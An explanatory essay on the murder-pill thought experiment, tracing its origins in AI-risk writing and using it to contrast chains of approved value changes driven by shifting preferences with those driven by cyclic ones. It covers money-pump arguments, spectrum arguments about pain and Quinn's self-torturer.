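# Shifting evaluators and intransitive preferences: two ways a chain of approved value changes can go wrong

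## The murder pill and the terms needed to analyse it

The murder pill is a thought experiment about people who can change their own values. It imagines a simplified Mohandas Gandhi, a perfect pacifist, who is offered a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, even for $1 million, because he is still a pacifist when he decides and knows that people would die if he took it. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he still would not kill anyone with 99% of his reluctance, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. The same offer is then made repeatedly. If he keeps finding each pill as good a bargain as the one before, he eventually becomes the murderer he first refused to become.

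The problem extends well beyond murder. A person can approve every step in a series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. This can happen because each change alters the values the person uses to judge the next one. It can also happen when the person's values stay fixed but are circular, so that they approve each step but not the overall change. An onlooker who knew only that the person approved each step and was originally horrified by the destination could not tell which had happened.

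### Where the story came from

The version with a single pill came first. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, answered people who thought it impossible to build a very powerful AI that would stay friendly to humans. They argued that such a system could rewrite its own code and so break any constraint its makers had put on it. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. His example, which did not yet involve Gandhi, was "I would not knowingly swallow a pill that made me enjoy committing murder", because he currently prefers his fellow humans not to die.

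By 2010 the story featured Gandhi. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used him to argue that most utility functions, the rules that score outcomes by how much an agent wants them, should be stable under reflection. They argued that an agent able to edit its own utility function would usually choose to keep it, provided that the agent can correctly predict what the edit will do. Yudkowsky retells the Gandhi version on his personal website, but only as a rough argument that self-improving minds will tend to preserve their original motives.

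The single-pill argument depends on how the agent predicts and judges the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. It concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Gandhi meets both conditions, because he foresees the killings and judges them as the pacifist he is now. If he judged the future by the preferences the pill would give him, he might expect to be perfectly content and take it.

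The name "murder pill" appears in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), an October 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post specifies that the pill would make murder seem acceptable and leave every other value alone. It also describes Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He would refuse a pill that cured him permanently and without side effects, because he does not want his future self to live under what he now takes to be a delusion. Charlie refuses on the same grounds as Gandhi, since his present outlook condemns the outlook the pill would give him. Yet people tend to feel that the cases differ, and erratio wanted to know why. Together, the cases show that we can predict someone will refuse a change their present values condemn, but we can't conclude from this alone that refusing is a good choice.

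Writers on AI still use the single-pill example. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. It argues that people would refuse the pill even if offered a reward, and asks why a self-improving superintelligence would be any more willing to delete its own concern for humans.

The repeated offer is a later addition with a different purpose. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) wanted to know when a slippery-slope argument is sound. He imagined a human explaining such arguments to an alien. The human says that if we ban Holocaust denial, we may end up banning unpopular religions, and the alien replies that we could ban just the first. The reply is fair, and it also applies to Gandhi, who could take the first pill, keep the money, and stop. Alexander uses Gandhi's story to explain why stopping might be harder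 than it sounds. He includes a rule for how much change each successive Gandhi will tolerate, and proposes a self-imposed "fence" as the way out. A reader, scmbradley, noticed that each pill must remove one percentage point of the original reluctance, not 1% of whatever remains. This matters because a hundred pills of one point each leave no reluctance, while a hundred cuts of 1% would leave more than a third of it.

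The argument for refusing the single pill gives Gandhi no reason to refuse here, at least if he considers only the next pill. He foresees what that pill will do and judges it by his current values, and by those values a million dollars for charity outweighs a barely noticeable loss of scruple. Explaining exactly what goes wrong after that requires a few terms, most of which are standard in decision theory and economics but have looser meanings in everyday speech.

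### Preferences and cycles

A preference is one person's comparison of two options, all things considered. Someone who likes the taste of cake better but picks the fruit for the sake of their teeth prefers the fruit. In a comment on erratio's post, Alicorn pointed out that whether anyone could persuade Charlie to take the cure also depends on what else he values. If he cares about his family, and his depression hurts them, he might prefer to take it even though he still believes it would delude him.

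The options compared below are states. A state describes everything about a person's situation that bears on the comparison, which can include the values the person would have in it. For Gandhi, a state covers both his bank balance and his reluctance to kill, so "one pill taken" is a single state with a good feature, the money, and a bad one, the weaker reluctance. Gandhi does not have to be a murderer to rank a state in which he is one, and he can rank it very low.

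To strictly prefer A to B is to rank A above B, with no tie, so by definition nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. A shopper who finds two identical tins of tomatoes equally good has no strict preference between them. The same shopper strictly prefers a fresh loaf to a stale one at the same price, and would not swap it back. All preferences from here on are strict, because if ties were allowed, a person could drift a long way through swaps they merely did not mind, which is different from approving each one.

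A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. For example, most people would expect a commuter who prefers the train to the coach, and the coach to driving, to prefer the train to driving.

A cycle is a set of preferences, all held at one time, that run in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Even a sensible-looking rule can produce one. Suppose a flat-hunter compares flats two at a time on rent, size and quiet, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. From cheapest to most expensive, the flats are the one by the station, the one over the bakery and the one by the park. From largest to smallest, the order is bakery, park, station. From quietest to noisiest, it is park, station, bakery. The station flat beats the bakery flat on rent and quiet, the bakery flat beats the park flat on rent and size, and the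 park flat beats the station flat on size and quiet. The flat-hunter has no favourite, despite using the same rule throughout and not changing their mind about anything.

Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are never transitive, because transitivity would require preferring A to C. But preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C but finds A and C equally good.

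### Evaluators, chains and endorsed steps

An evaluator is a person, or a person at a particular time, with the preferences they use to judge a step. One person can therefore be several evaluators. Alexander describes sitting down to a computer game firmly intending to be in bed by midnight, then wanting ten more minutes when midnight comes. The player in the early evening and the player at midnight rank the same two options differently, so they count here as two evaluators.

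A chain is a series of states in which someone approved each step from one state to the next. For example, a couple repaint their kitchen, decide that the cupboards now look shabby and replace them, then replace the floor for the same reason. This chain has three steps and four states, including the original kitchen.

A step is endorsed if the evaluator in place just before it prefers taking it to staying put. The forum post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* gives an everyday example, allergy medicine, which it compares with Gandhi's pill. People with untreated hay fever have to care about pollen, because unless they avoid it they sneeze too much to think straight. Most of them would gladly take a drug that made pollen stop mattering to them. Nobody finds this sinister, although the step they endorse changes what they care about.

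The definition has two limits. The person must approve before the step, so a reluctant child whose parents make them go to swimming lessons, and who later loves swimming, did not endorse the first lesson. The person also compares the step only with staying put, so endorsing it does not mean approving of what it makes likely next or of where the chain will end.

### The two structures in symbols

The starting state is s₀, the state after one step is s₁, and so on up to the final state sₙ. A ≻ B means that the evaluator strictly prefers A to B.

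With a **fixed evaluator**, the same preferences judge every step, so there is one relation ≻ for the whole chain. The trouble arises when

sᵢ₊₁ ≻ sᵢ for every i from 0 to n − 1, and yet s₀ ≻ sₙ.

Each state ranks above the one before it, and the first ranks above the last, which is impossible if the ranking is transitive. From s₁ ≻ s₀ and s₂ ≻ s₁, transitivity gives s₂ ≻ s₀. Adding s₃ ≻ s₂ gives s₃ ≻ s₀, and continuing along the chain gives sₙ ≻ s₀, which contradicts s₀ ≻ sₙ. Such an evaluator must therefore have cyclic preferences. The flat-hunter is an example with n = 2. They would move from the park to the bakery and then to the station, endorsing both moves, and would then prefer to be back by the park.

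With a **shifting evaluator**, each step changes the preferences that judge the next step. One relation is no longer enough, so write ≻ᵢ for the preferences of the evaluator in state sᵢ. The trouble now arises when

sᵢ₊₁ ≻ᵢ sᵢ for every i from 0 to n − 1, and yet s₀ ≻₀ sₙ.

Each evaluator prefers the next state to their own, while the original evaluator prefers the start to the finish. This can happen even when every evaluator's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone who happily drinks cheap wine is considering an evening course in wine tasting. They would enjoy the course, but they would rather stay ignorant than become a person who spends their savings on a cellar. Let s₀ be no course, s₁ the course, and s₂ the course followed by the cellar. At the start, their ranking from best to worst is s₁, s₀, s₂. The course educates their palate, and their ranking becomes s₂, s₁, s₀. Both rankings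 are transitive, yet the person endorses the course, then the cellar, and ends up with the outcome they originally ranked last.

If the relations ≻₀, ≻₁ and so on were all the same, the shifting formula would become the fixed one, and the proof above would apply. So when every evaluator in such a chain has transitive preferences, at least two of them must disagree about something. Both structures also need at least two steps, because with only one, a single evaluator would have to prefer s₁ to s₀ and s₀ to s₁ at once. This is why the puzzle was absent from the original story, in which one pill is taken or refused, and arose only when a second pill was added.

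The difference matters because a fixed evaluator who endorses every step but rejects the result has a fault in their preferences even before anyone takes a step. When the evaluator shifts, successive sets of preferences disagree, but each set may be faultless on its own.

Neither formula includes the preferences of the person who has arrived at sₙ, because that person doesn't judge any step in the chain. The structure is the same whether the wine drinker loves the cellar or comes to regret it. In practice, the two structures can also occur together. A person's values could change along the way and also contain a cycle at some point, and finding the change would not show that the cycle was harmless.

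## Fixed preferences that run in a circle

Someone might have a sweet tooth but also want to limit how much sugar they eat. They are choosing between three cups of coffee, A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. They can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, so in each of those pairs they prefer the cup with less sugar. They can taste the difference between A and C, so of those two they prefer C, the sweeter one. They therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

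In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the coffee drinker as an example of cyclic preferences. Like the flat-hunter, the drinker is a fixed evaluator, whose tastes stay the same from cup to cup.

Each of the three comparisons has a sensible motive, so it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with them as a set. The best-known argument that something is wrong uses a money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free.

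### Mr. S. and the department head

The argument goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the rank. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate for $25, then from associate to full for another $25. The head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too.

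Davidson and colleagues held that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers nothing else. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show him paying for something he could have had for free, which is the slightly different lesson later writers drew. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

### The standard pump, and how foresight stops it

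In the now-standard version, the coffee drinker starts with A, the one-lump cup. A trader offers up to three swaps, each available only if the drinker accepted the one before.

The trader first offers C for A, and the drinker accepts because they prefer C. The trader then offers B for C, and the drinker accepts again. Finally, the trader offers the one-lump cup back for B and a penny. The drinker prefers A to B by more than a penny's worth, so they also prefer A⁻ (the one-lump cup with a penny gone) to B, and they accept. They now have the cup they started with and one penny less.

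This is a chain of three endorsed steps, from A to C to B to A⁻, and the drinker prefers the start to the finish. They already preferred the start after two trades, when they held B and would rather have had A. But someone with these preferences would rather have a different cup whichever one they hold, so we learn little from their ending up with B. The penny makes the loss hard to explain away, because A⁻ is the same cup as A with a penny missing.

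The drinker made these trades by myopic choice, judging each step as if it were their last choice. If they didn't know what offers were coming, they just lost to someone better informed, which can happen to anyone. A convincing pump therefore has to work on someone who knows all the offers in advance. Such a person can use backward induction, predicting their later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones.

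The drinker reasons backward from the last trade, where they would trade B for A⁻. So accepting the second trade would lead to A⁻, and refusing it would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they would refuse. This means that accepting the first trade leads to C, and refusing it leaves them with A. They prefer C to A, so they accept. They end up with three lumps and pay nothing.

By the late 1990s many decision theorists thought this settled the matter. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz recalls that he had argued the same way before finding, in the autumn of 1997, a pump that works on people who look ahead. His trader has three rounds and repeats any refused offer in the next one. The drinker will accept whatever is offered in the last round, since nothing follows it, and by the same reasoning they will accept in the second round too. So in the first round, accepting leads to three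 trades and A⁻, while refusing leads to two trades and B. They prefer A⁻ to B, so they make all three trades and lose the penny.

This reasoning has a weakness. The drinker has to predict what they would do after refusing an offer that, by backward induction, they should have accepted. Someone who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that they will choose rationally next time, and without that confidence the predictions are unjustified.

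### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by rearranging the offers. The drinker again starts with A and knows everything in advance. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and refusing one brings the next:

1. Pay a penny and keep the one-lump cup (A⁻).
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the drinker would choose C over A. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, so the second choice is effectively between B and C, and they would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, so the first choice is effectively between A⁻ and B, and they take A⁻.

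The opening offer amounts to "give me a penny", which makes sense to the drinker only as protection against their own later choices. They know that if they keep A for now, they will soon swap it for B, and they would rather lose a penny than let that happen.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, which allows a more careful proof that assumes nothing about how people behave after an irrational choice. Suppose it is rational to refuse the penny offer. Then the drinker reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, and still trusts their own judgement. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B. Then they reach the third offer, still without a mistake and still trusting their judgement, and take C. But they could foresee this at the second offer, and they prefer B to C, so refusing B was not rational. They would therefore take B at the second offer. Knowing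 this at the start, they are choosing between A⁻ and B, and they prefer A⁻, so refusing the penny offer was not rational either.

The loss can be large. If a one-cent difference doesn't change any preference in the cycle, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the list of offers until the drinker pays $1,000,000.02 at the start to keep a cup they already own. The pump also works on cycles of any length, because the trader can add an offer for each extra option.

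The drinker's opening choice is the best one they have, and Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible. He finds the irrationality in the drinker's preferences, because only their circular structure stops the drinker from refusing everything and ending up with A.

### The same preferences from start to finish

All this reasoning predicts the drinker's later choices from their present preferences, which works only if those preferences stay the same. Gustafsson explicitly holds the agent's preferences constant throughout the decision problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz likewise stipulate that someone who swapped A for C would still prefer B to C afterwards.

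When the argument is applied to chains of approved changes, its most important assumption is that preferences stay fixed. If the first sip of a sweeter coffee changed the drinker's tastes, different evaluators would be making the successive trades. The drinker could then lose a penny even though no evaluator had cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz gives a similar example in which a trader repeatedly takes money from a married couple who merely disagree with each other.

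In his footnotes, Gustafsson answers several writers, including Robert Nozick, who object that people must be free to revise their preferences. He sees nothing irrational in revising them, but thinks this is irrelevant because the argument is about people who have preferences with a certain structure. That they could avoid trouble by switching to other preferences is no defense of the ones they have. If the drinker has to give up the cyclic preferences to keep their money, the argument has succeeded. Sven Ove Hansson suggested that new offers might themselves cause the change of preference. Gustafsson replies that the agent in his cases knows about every offer from the start, so none of them is new.

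In another footnote, Gustafsson responds to a defence by Brian Hedden, who compares the money pump to a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden argues that since we don't usually call either player irrational, we shouldn't blame someone whose earlier and later selves fail to cooperate. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma exists only because the players want different things. The drinker's successive selves all have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so one would expect them to do better.

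That answer seems right for the coffee drinker, but only because the drinker's earlier and later selves have the same preferences. When each step changes the person's preferences, as each pill would change Gandhi's reluctance to kill, the earlier and later selves are much more like two players who want different things.

Davidson and colleagues had already considered changing preferences in 1955. In their example, someone prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x later. They proposed counting x at the two times as two different alternatives, which removes the cycle. They also noticed that Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, so each choice could express a sound momentary ranking. They therefore treated a preference as a lasting disposition and a choice as evidence for it. They would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr. S. if they had learned that he changed his mind partway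 through.

### Paying a little for what one prefers

The pump has other premises, and critics have attacked most of them. The pump works only if the drinker prefers A⁻ to B, and so is willing to give up something for the cup they like better. Gustafsson assumes that if someone strictly prefers X to Y, they would still prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y. People who don't care about money do nothing irrational by losing it, so the trader must charge them something they do care about.

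A critic can object that some people care only about things that come in whole units. A penny is the smallest coin, and having one lump rather than two may not be worth a penny to the drinker. Gustafsson answers that the trader can charge a chance of a penny instead. The drinker then loses the penny only some of the time, but the trader still risks nothing.

### Choosing without regard to the past

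Backward induction also assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that the rational choice at a given point depends only on the options the person can still reach, not on the plans they made or the offers they turned down earlier. The title of a forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, sums up the usual complaint.

The best-known alternative is the philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute choice, which means settling on a plan and then carrying it out. A resolute drinker decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, does so, and keeps A without paying anything.

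The difficulty comes at the third offer. The drinker has A, the trader offers C, and the drinker prefers C after taking into account everything they care about. If they refuse, they act against their own preference at the moment of choosing, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. Avoiding the loss of a penny was a good reason to adopt the plan, but it doesn't justify refusing now, when the alternative is a coffee they would rather have.

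McClennen offered an answer to this in his 1990 book, and Rabinowicz explains it. Committing to a plan changes how one later evaluates the options, so the resolute drinker would come to prefer A to C and feel no temptation. But then they no longer have the preferences they started with. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." The resolute drinker in this version has become a shifting evaluator, although the shift works in their favour.

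Another problem, according to Rabinowicz, is that a resolute person must first find an outcome worth planning for, and a cycle may not leave one. He calls a cycle benign if the person could still choose rationally from the whole set of options, and vicious if they could not. Someone with a vicious cycle has no plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids this by requiring that any rational way of evaluating options always leave something acceptable to choose.

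### How finely to describe a cup of coffee

Another way out is to describe the options in more detail. The drinker could say that they prefer A⁻ to B in general, but prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". They could then refuse the penny offer without violating any of their preferences.

Sometimes a finer description of the outcomes is plainly right. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if we count staying at home as a single outcome. Maurice dislikes staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, because that would seem cowardly, so staying at home instead of mountaineering and staying at home instead of visiting Rome are different outcomes to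 him.

But if every difference counted, we could explain away any cycle like this, and the rule against cycles would forbid nothing. Gustafsson therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This still lets us explain away Maurice's cycle, since a person may reasonably care about cowardice, but not the drinker's, because Gustafsson thinks it irrational to mind, for its own sake, that one could have kept A. In the standard pump, the chance to keep A for free has gone by the time the trader asks for the penny, so it is a sunk cost. In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker still has that chance when the trader asks but knows they would not use it, so Gustafsson counts it as lost as well.

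His rule seems to give contradictory results in the coffee example. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, but one and three count as different outcomes. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps taste the same as three.

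The reply about sunk costs is probably the easiest part of the argument to resist. Gustafsson acknowledges that the reply goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, since it restricts what people may care about. Someone who thinks it reasonable to hate being taken advantage of could accept the backward induction and still refuse to pay the penny.

### Does being exploitable make someone irrational?

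Even if the pump works, showing that the drinker is irrational takes a further step. Gustafsson relies on the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He adds that being rational can't be a matter of luck, so preferences that would force a person into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. By this argument, the drinker's preferences are irrational even if the drinker will never meet such a trader.

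Rabinowicz was not persuaded, even though he had invented the money pump that works on people who plan ahead. He argued that we can judge preferences by their consequences or by the reasons for them, and that the two verdicts may differ. He compared the drinker to someone who expects brainwashing to make them too sceptical about some claim. That person is right not to adopt their future opinion now, yet a persistent bookmaker can sell them a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If they are reasonable despite being exploitable, perhaps the drinker is too. But Rabinowicz himself noted that the person awaiting brainwashing expects their judgement to get worse, while the drinker expects their preferences to stay the same. A defence of the shifting evaluator may therefore not apply to someone with fixed preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in their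 joint paper.

The argument may not need a trader. In 2013 Gustafsson suggested offering all three options at once, since whichever one the person took, they would prefer another. The 1955 paper described Mr. S. in a similar way. Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when three options are available. Maurice could happily choose Rome from all three. Even a person with a genuine cycle might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available. Levy concludes that neither version of the money pump shows anything wrong with cyclic preferences.

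His objection is strong against the single choice from three but weaker against the Upfront Money Pump, published six years later, where backward induction turns each decision into a comparison of two cups. Arif Ahmed has proposed that the drinker should still look at the full menu and avoid any option that could lead to a result they wouldn't have picked from it. A drinker who followed this rule would refuse to pay the penny. Gustafsson responds with a more elaborate pump that uses gambles instead of cups. Both opening options lead to a result the person wouldn't have picked, so they can't use Ahmed's rule to choose between them.

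*Disorderly Preferences*, a chapter of Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023), defends cyclic preferences in another way. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, Andreou agrees that rational people don't knowingly let themselves be pumped, but she denies that they always act on their preferences. People also sort options into categories such as "good" and "terrible", and she thinks a rational person makes sure that a series of choices doesn't end in a worse category than it had to. This rule covers someone who accepts severe pain through many tiny steps, but someone who ends up with the same cup of coffee and a penny less is hardly in a worse category. To handle money pumps, Andreou therefore adds that it is irrational to end up with something that is worse than another available option in one respect and otherwise the same.

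Thoma thinks preferences are enough without the categories. She uses a rule from the theory of tournaments, under which one option "covers" another if the person prefers it to the other and to everything the other beats. A rational person never picks a covered option. A covers A⁻, because the drinker prefers A to A⁻ and to B, the only cup A⁻ beats. Nothing covers A, B or C. The drinker may therefore end up with any of the three cups, but not with a penny missing.

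Gustafsson considers the same rule and finds that it fails when the drinker applies it afresh at each trade, because once they have given up A, nothing is left to cover A⁻. Thoma applies the rule to the whole series, including options the drinker has already passed up. In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker must then at some point turn down an option they prefer. Gustafsson thinks turning it down is irrational at that moment. Andreou and Thoma think reason can require it, because they hold that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice follows the person's preferences.

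## Long series of small steps judged by one person

Gustafsson's coffee drinker compares only three cups, so it is easy to see that their preferences form a circle. A similar series with hundreds of tiny steps and a horrifying last state begins to resemble the murder pill. But in the cases below nobody's values change, so the evaluator stays the same throughout.

### The spectrum of pains

The best-known series of this kind compares pains. According to the philosopher Theron Pummer, Stuart Rachels devised the example and Larry Temkin based a 1996 argument on it. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, labels each outcome with a letter. A is a year of excruciating agony. B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of slightly milder pain than B, and the duration keeps doubling through the alphabet. Z is 2²⁵ years (more than 33 million) of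 something like the pain of a hangnail. The lives containing these pains are all equally long and otherwise neutral, perhaps because the person is unconscious when not in pain.

A spectrum argument is one in which many small steps each seem to be improvements, while the last state seems worse than the first. This one rests on three claims:

1. A pain that is slightly milder than another but lasts much longer is worse.
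2. A very long mild discomfort is not worse than a short torture.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

These claims can't all be true. The first claim implies that B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on until Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then worse than A, which contradicts the second claim. The argument also assumes that a finite number of small steps leads from agony to a hangnail. If each reduction in intensity were half the size of the last, the series might never reach the hangnail.

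Many people go further than the second claim and judge that Z is better than A, which makes their judgements cyclic. The argument is about what is better, and someone might prefer what is worse, but a person whose preferences followed these judgements would be a fixed evaluator with cyclic preferences. Suppose they start at Z and can repeatedly halve the duration of their pain by making it slightly more intense. They would endorse all 25 steps from Z back to A, and so exchange a hangnail for a year of agony.

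### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Temkin give up the third claim. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts the Internal Aspects View, on which an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, with the Essentially Comparative View, on which it also depends on the alternative. On the second view, duration might matter most when we compare A with B, and intensity when we compare A with Z, so the outcomes would have no fixed places on a single scale. In *Reply to Horta* (2014), Temkin still agrees that two outcomes can't each be better than the other.

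The obvious problem is that someone choosing among all the outcomes from A to Z might find a better alternative to whichever one they picked. Nebel considers the reply that we could still sort outcomes into good, bad and neither, and so at least avoid choosing a bad one over a good one. He then shows that the comparisons Rachels and Temkin rely on would make this sorting impossible too.

Nebel adds the same three years of ecstasy to every outcome in the series and supposes that this is just enough to make A neutral overall. Readers who think a year of agony needs more compensation can add more. Each outcome still seems worse than the one before, and A still seems worse than Z. Some of the outcomes are surely bad, such as D, which has eight years of severe pain. Whatever is worse than something bad is also bad, just as anyone taller than a tall person is tall. So every outcome from E to Z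 is bad too. But A is worse than Z, so A must also be bad, which contradicts the supposition that A is neutral.

This argument doesn't use transitivity, so rejecting transitivity doesn't answer it. Anyone who accepts all the comparisons must say that something worse than a bad outcome might not be bad, or that nothing is good or bad. Either claim is much harder to accept than a failure of transitivity, so we have a strong reason to doubt at least one of the comparisons.

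### Finding a step that fails

If transitivity holds and the hangnail isn't worse than the agony, then at least one step from A to Z does not make things worse. That step might cross a threshold of intensity, above which pain is so bad that no amount of milder pain could be worse. But pains just above and just below the threshold would feel almost alike, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference could outweigh any number of extra years of pain.

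Vagueness may make this easier to accept. Thomas (2022), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, starts with a standard sorites paradox, an argument that exploits a word without a sharp boundary. In a line of 1,000 people, the first is 2.5 metres tall and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the one before. If a millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, then the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall. Nobody accepts this conclusion, so one of the steps must fail, although we can't say which.

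One theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, explains why the bad step is so hard to find. On this theory, "tall" has many acceptable precise cut-offs. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and borderline otherwise. On every cut-off, someone in the line is tall and the next person isn't, so it is true that such a pair exists, but which pair it is depends on the cut-off. For any particular pair, the claim that the millimetre makes no difference holds on nearly every cut-off, so it is nearly true. A few nearly true premises are safe to reason from, but a thousand of them can lead to a false conclusion.

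This explanation must also apply to Thomas's spectrum argument about pleasures, which range from a short ecstasy to a very long pleasure that one barely notices. Here, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. If we weaken an ecstatic pleasure very slightly and double its length, the result seems to outdo the original, since such a slight weakening surely can't stop it being ecstatic. After enough repetitions, the faint pleasure seems to outdo the ecstasy, even though it is never ecstatic. The mistake is the same as with "tall", because one step crosses the vague boundary of "ecstatic". "Outdoes" is transitive throughout, so there is no cycle.

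Rachels and Derek Parfit object that spectrum arguments are not sorites arguments, because each step in a spectrum is supposed to make things better or worse, while a step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference. Thomas replies that each step in the "outdoes" series is also supposed to make a difference, but that vagueness still explains what goes wrong there.

He also shows how to extract an ordinary sorites, with the same form as the argument about height, from the original argument about pleasures. An intensity is "super" if, for any ecstatic pleasure, some pleasure of that intensity would be better. The level just below ecstasy seems to be super, and one small reduction in intensity doesn't seem to change whether a level is super, so we conclude that even the faintest pleasure is super.

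Thomas doesn't claim that vagueness answers every spectrum argument, and Nebel suggests it only tentatively. Appealing to vagueness means giving up the first claim without being able to point to an exception. But we already accept this for "tall", so it seems a minor drawback.

Others, including Parfit, Ruth Chang and Toby Handfield, hold that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as each other. One such pair of neighbours in the series would be enough to break the chain of reasoning. Thomas points out that this alone doesn't explain why the step between them looked like a clear improvement. Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that when one end of the series is far worse than the other, only an extreme failure of comparability would block the argument. Their worry also applies to vagueness.

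### Accepting the ranking or explaining it away

Another option is to reject the second claim and accept that 33 million years with a hangnail would be worse than a year of agony. Yudkowsky has defended a similar ranking across people. He would rather have one person tortured for 50 years than have an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Most philosophers find this very hard to believe. But nobody can really imagine 33 million years, so our intuition about Z may be the least reliable one in the argument.

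Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore trace the conflict to a rule of thumb. When two pains are about equally intense, we ignore the difference in intensity and judge by duration, but when they differ as much as agony and a hangnail, we judge by intensity. The rule may work well for single comparisons, but it can produce a cycle over a long series. They argue that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw this. Their account explains why all the judgements are tempting, but it isn't enough to determine which of the many possible revisions to choose.

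### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) applied the problem to a person's own choices. He imagined someone permanently attached to a device that passes an electric current through their body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week, the self-torturer can try out all the settings and then either stay where they are or advance by one. Each advance earns them $10,000, but they can never permanently go back. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but they can between settings far enough apart.

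At every setting, the self-torturer prefers to advance, because they would feel no worse and have another $10,000. At setting 1,000 they would have $10 million and, as White (2017) notes, would gladly return all of it to turn the device off. So they prefer 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but they also prefer 0 to 1,000. This fits the formula for a fixed evaluator, with n = 1,000. They know from the start what offers are coming, so surprise doesn't explain the cycle.

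These preferences also look ordinary. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that most people want more money, and most would refuse any sum if it meant being tortured for years. But the description combines three things that can occur separately: differences too small to notice, a vague boundary between pain worth accepting and pain not worth accepting, and a true cycle of preferences.

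### Differences too small to feel

The claim that the self-torturer "feels no worse" after advancing could mean that they can't tell the two settings apart, or that the settings feel exactly the same. The second can't be true of every neighbouring pair. Feeling exactly the same is transitive, so if 0 felt the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on, then 0 would feel the same as 1,000, which it doesn't. So some advances must change how the person feels, even if they never notice it at the time.

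Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to detect such differences. The self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Since they describe settings 0 and 1,000 differently, how often they use each description must change somewhere in between. They might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. Arntzenius and McCarthy take this as evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more. If the self-torturer takes these small differences into account, they will eventually find that another $10,000 isn't worth the extra pain, and the cycle disappears.

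Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the frequencies measure what matters to the self-torturer, who may simply care about how they feel now. More importantly, they think the puzzle remains even if each increase in pain is noticeable. Each slight increase still seems worth accepting for $100,000, the payment in their version, even though the resulting life of agony seems a terrible bargain.

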